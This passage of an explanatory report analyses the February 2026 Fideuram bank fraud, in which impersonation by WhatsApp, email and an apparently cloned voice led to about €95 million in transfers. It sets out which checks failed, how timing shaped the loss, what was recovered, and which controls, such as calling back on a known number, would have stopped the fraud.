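Signed credentials could help a bank or a finance minister prove that a genuine video is theirs. But criminals can use software that adds no credentials, or remove them by recording the screen. Many genuine files also have none, and platforms often strip them from uploads, so viewers can infer very little from a missing credential. The signature also doesn't prove that what a person says in the video is true.

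Content Credentials would hardly have helped the victims in the main cases in the database. Brightwell was on an ordinary phone call, and Hendricks did not ask for proof that a video was signed. The credentials are more useful to newsrooms, courts and platforms, which have time to inspect a file.

### The Fideuram fraud

In February 2026, fraudsters took about €95 million from Fideuram, the private bank of Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) reports that about €36 million was still missing in September. Fideuram and Intesa declined to comment.

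Paolo Molesini, Fideuram's chairman at the time, received a WhatsApp message, apparently from Intesa's chief executive, Carlo Messina, asking for urgent help with a foreign deal. A caller then posed as a lawyer Molesini knew personally, and Molesini recognised the voice, according to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026). Emails that seemed to come from the lawyer's firm supplied the account details.

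The press accounts describe the voice as an AI clone, but mention no recording or forensic test. Even if it was a clone, it was one part of the deception. Il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026) emphasises that the fraudsters used three channels, each of which made the others more believable.

*Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026) gives the most detail about the checks, based on a seizure decree from a Milan court.

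| Check | Why it failed | What might have worked |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's number | Molesini knew a different number for Messina, but the tone and references convinced him | Calling Messina on the number he knew |
| The lawyer's confirmation | The fraudsters supplied the lawyer | Calling the law firm's main number |
| Documents | The fraudsters sent a false power of attorney and payment instructions on the firm's headed paper | Asking the supposed signatories |
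| A second person | The head of finance had received a message from a false chief executive of Fideuram, telling him to expect the request | Asking the real chief executive in person |
| Payment controls | Eleven transfers left within three days | Holding large payments to new recipients until someone had confirmed them |

Fideuram had a second person in the process, the head of finance, but the fraudsters had already sent him a message. Molesini's request matched what the head of finance expected, so the message and the request seemed to confirm each other. A rule that two people must approve a payment would not have been enough without a rule about how each of them checks it.

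A call to Messina would probably have ended the fraud on the first day. It would have taken a few minutes, and nobody would have had to judge whether a voice was real. The demand for secrecy gave Molesini a reason not to consult other people, but it didn't rule out calling Messina, who had supposedly made the request.

A voice detector might also have helped. It would have had to run on Molesini's phone during the call, cope with the line quality and produce a warning that he took seriously. At best, that warning would have made him call back. The detector would not have flagged the WhatsApp messages or the emails.

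#### How delay affected the loss

The dates and amounts in Williams's account show how much timing mattered. The first transfer, of €4.98 million, went to a Portuguese company on 23 February. Six more, worth about €47.6 million, followed on 24 February, and four on 25 February took €42.6 million to Hong Kong. That day, the Portuguese bank BPI warned Fideuram that the transactions looked suspicious. But Reuters and il Giornale credit Fideuram's own controls with noticing the problem, and both accounts could be partly right.

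Fideuram got all of the Hong Kong money back, and €13.1 million remained frozen in Portugal. By these figures, €39.5 million is missing, slightly more than in the other reports, and all of it left in the first two days.

If Fideuram had held every transfer for two days, only the first €5 million would have left by 25 February. But BPI became suspicious because it could see money arriving, so with a delay and no other check, the warning might have come two days later. The delay would have helped mainly if someone had been required to call Messina during it.

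Fideuram or the courts secured more than half of the money, so recovery worked better than the headline loss suggests. Il Post explains that a receiving bank can often block a transfer if the warning arrives while the money is still in the account. The rest was much harder to trace once the fraudsters had converted it to cryptocurrency.

Prosecutors in Milan are investigating two more bank frauds that used cloned voices, according to il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l’IA truffate tre banche* (2026). A manager at one bank authorised about €24 million in May 2026, and a smaller bank lost about €2 million. Both banks recovered part of the money abroad.

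Fraudsters used the story of a secret deal before convincing voice clones existed. Williams describes a ring whose members posed as executives and persuaded employees to send money for confidential takeovers. An American court sentenced one man to 43 months in prison for the scheme in 2018. A company that confirmed such requests through a known number would have been protected against that ring, and would need to change very little to protect itself against a cloned voice.
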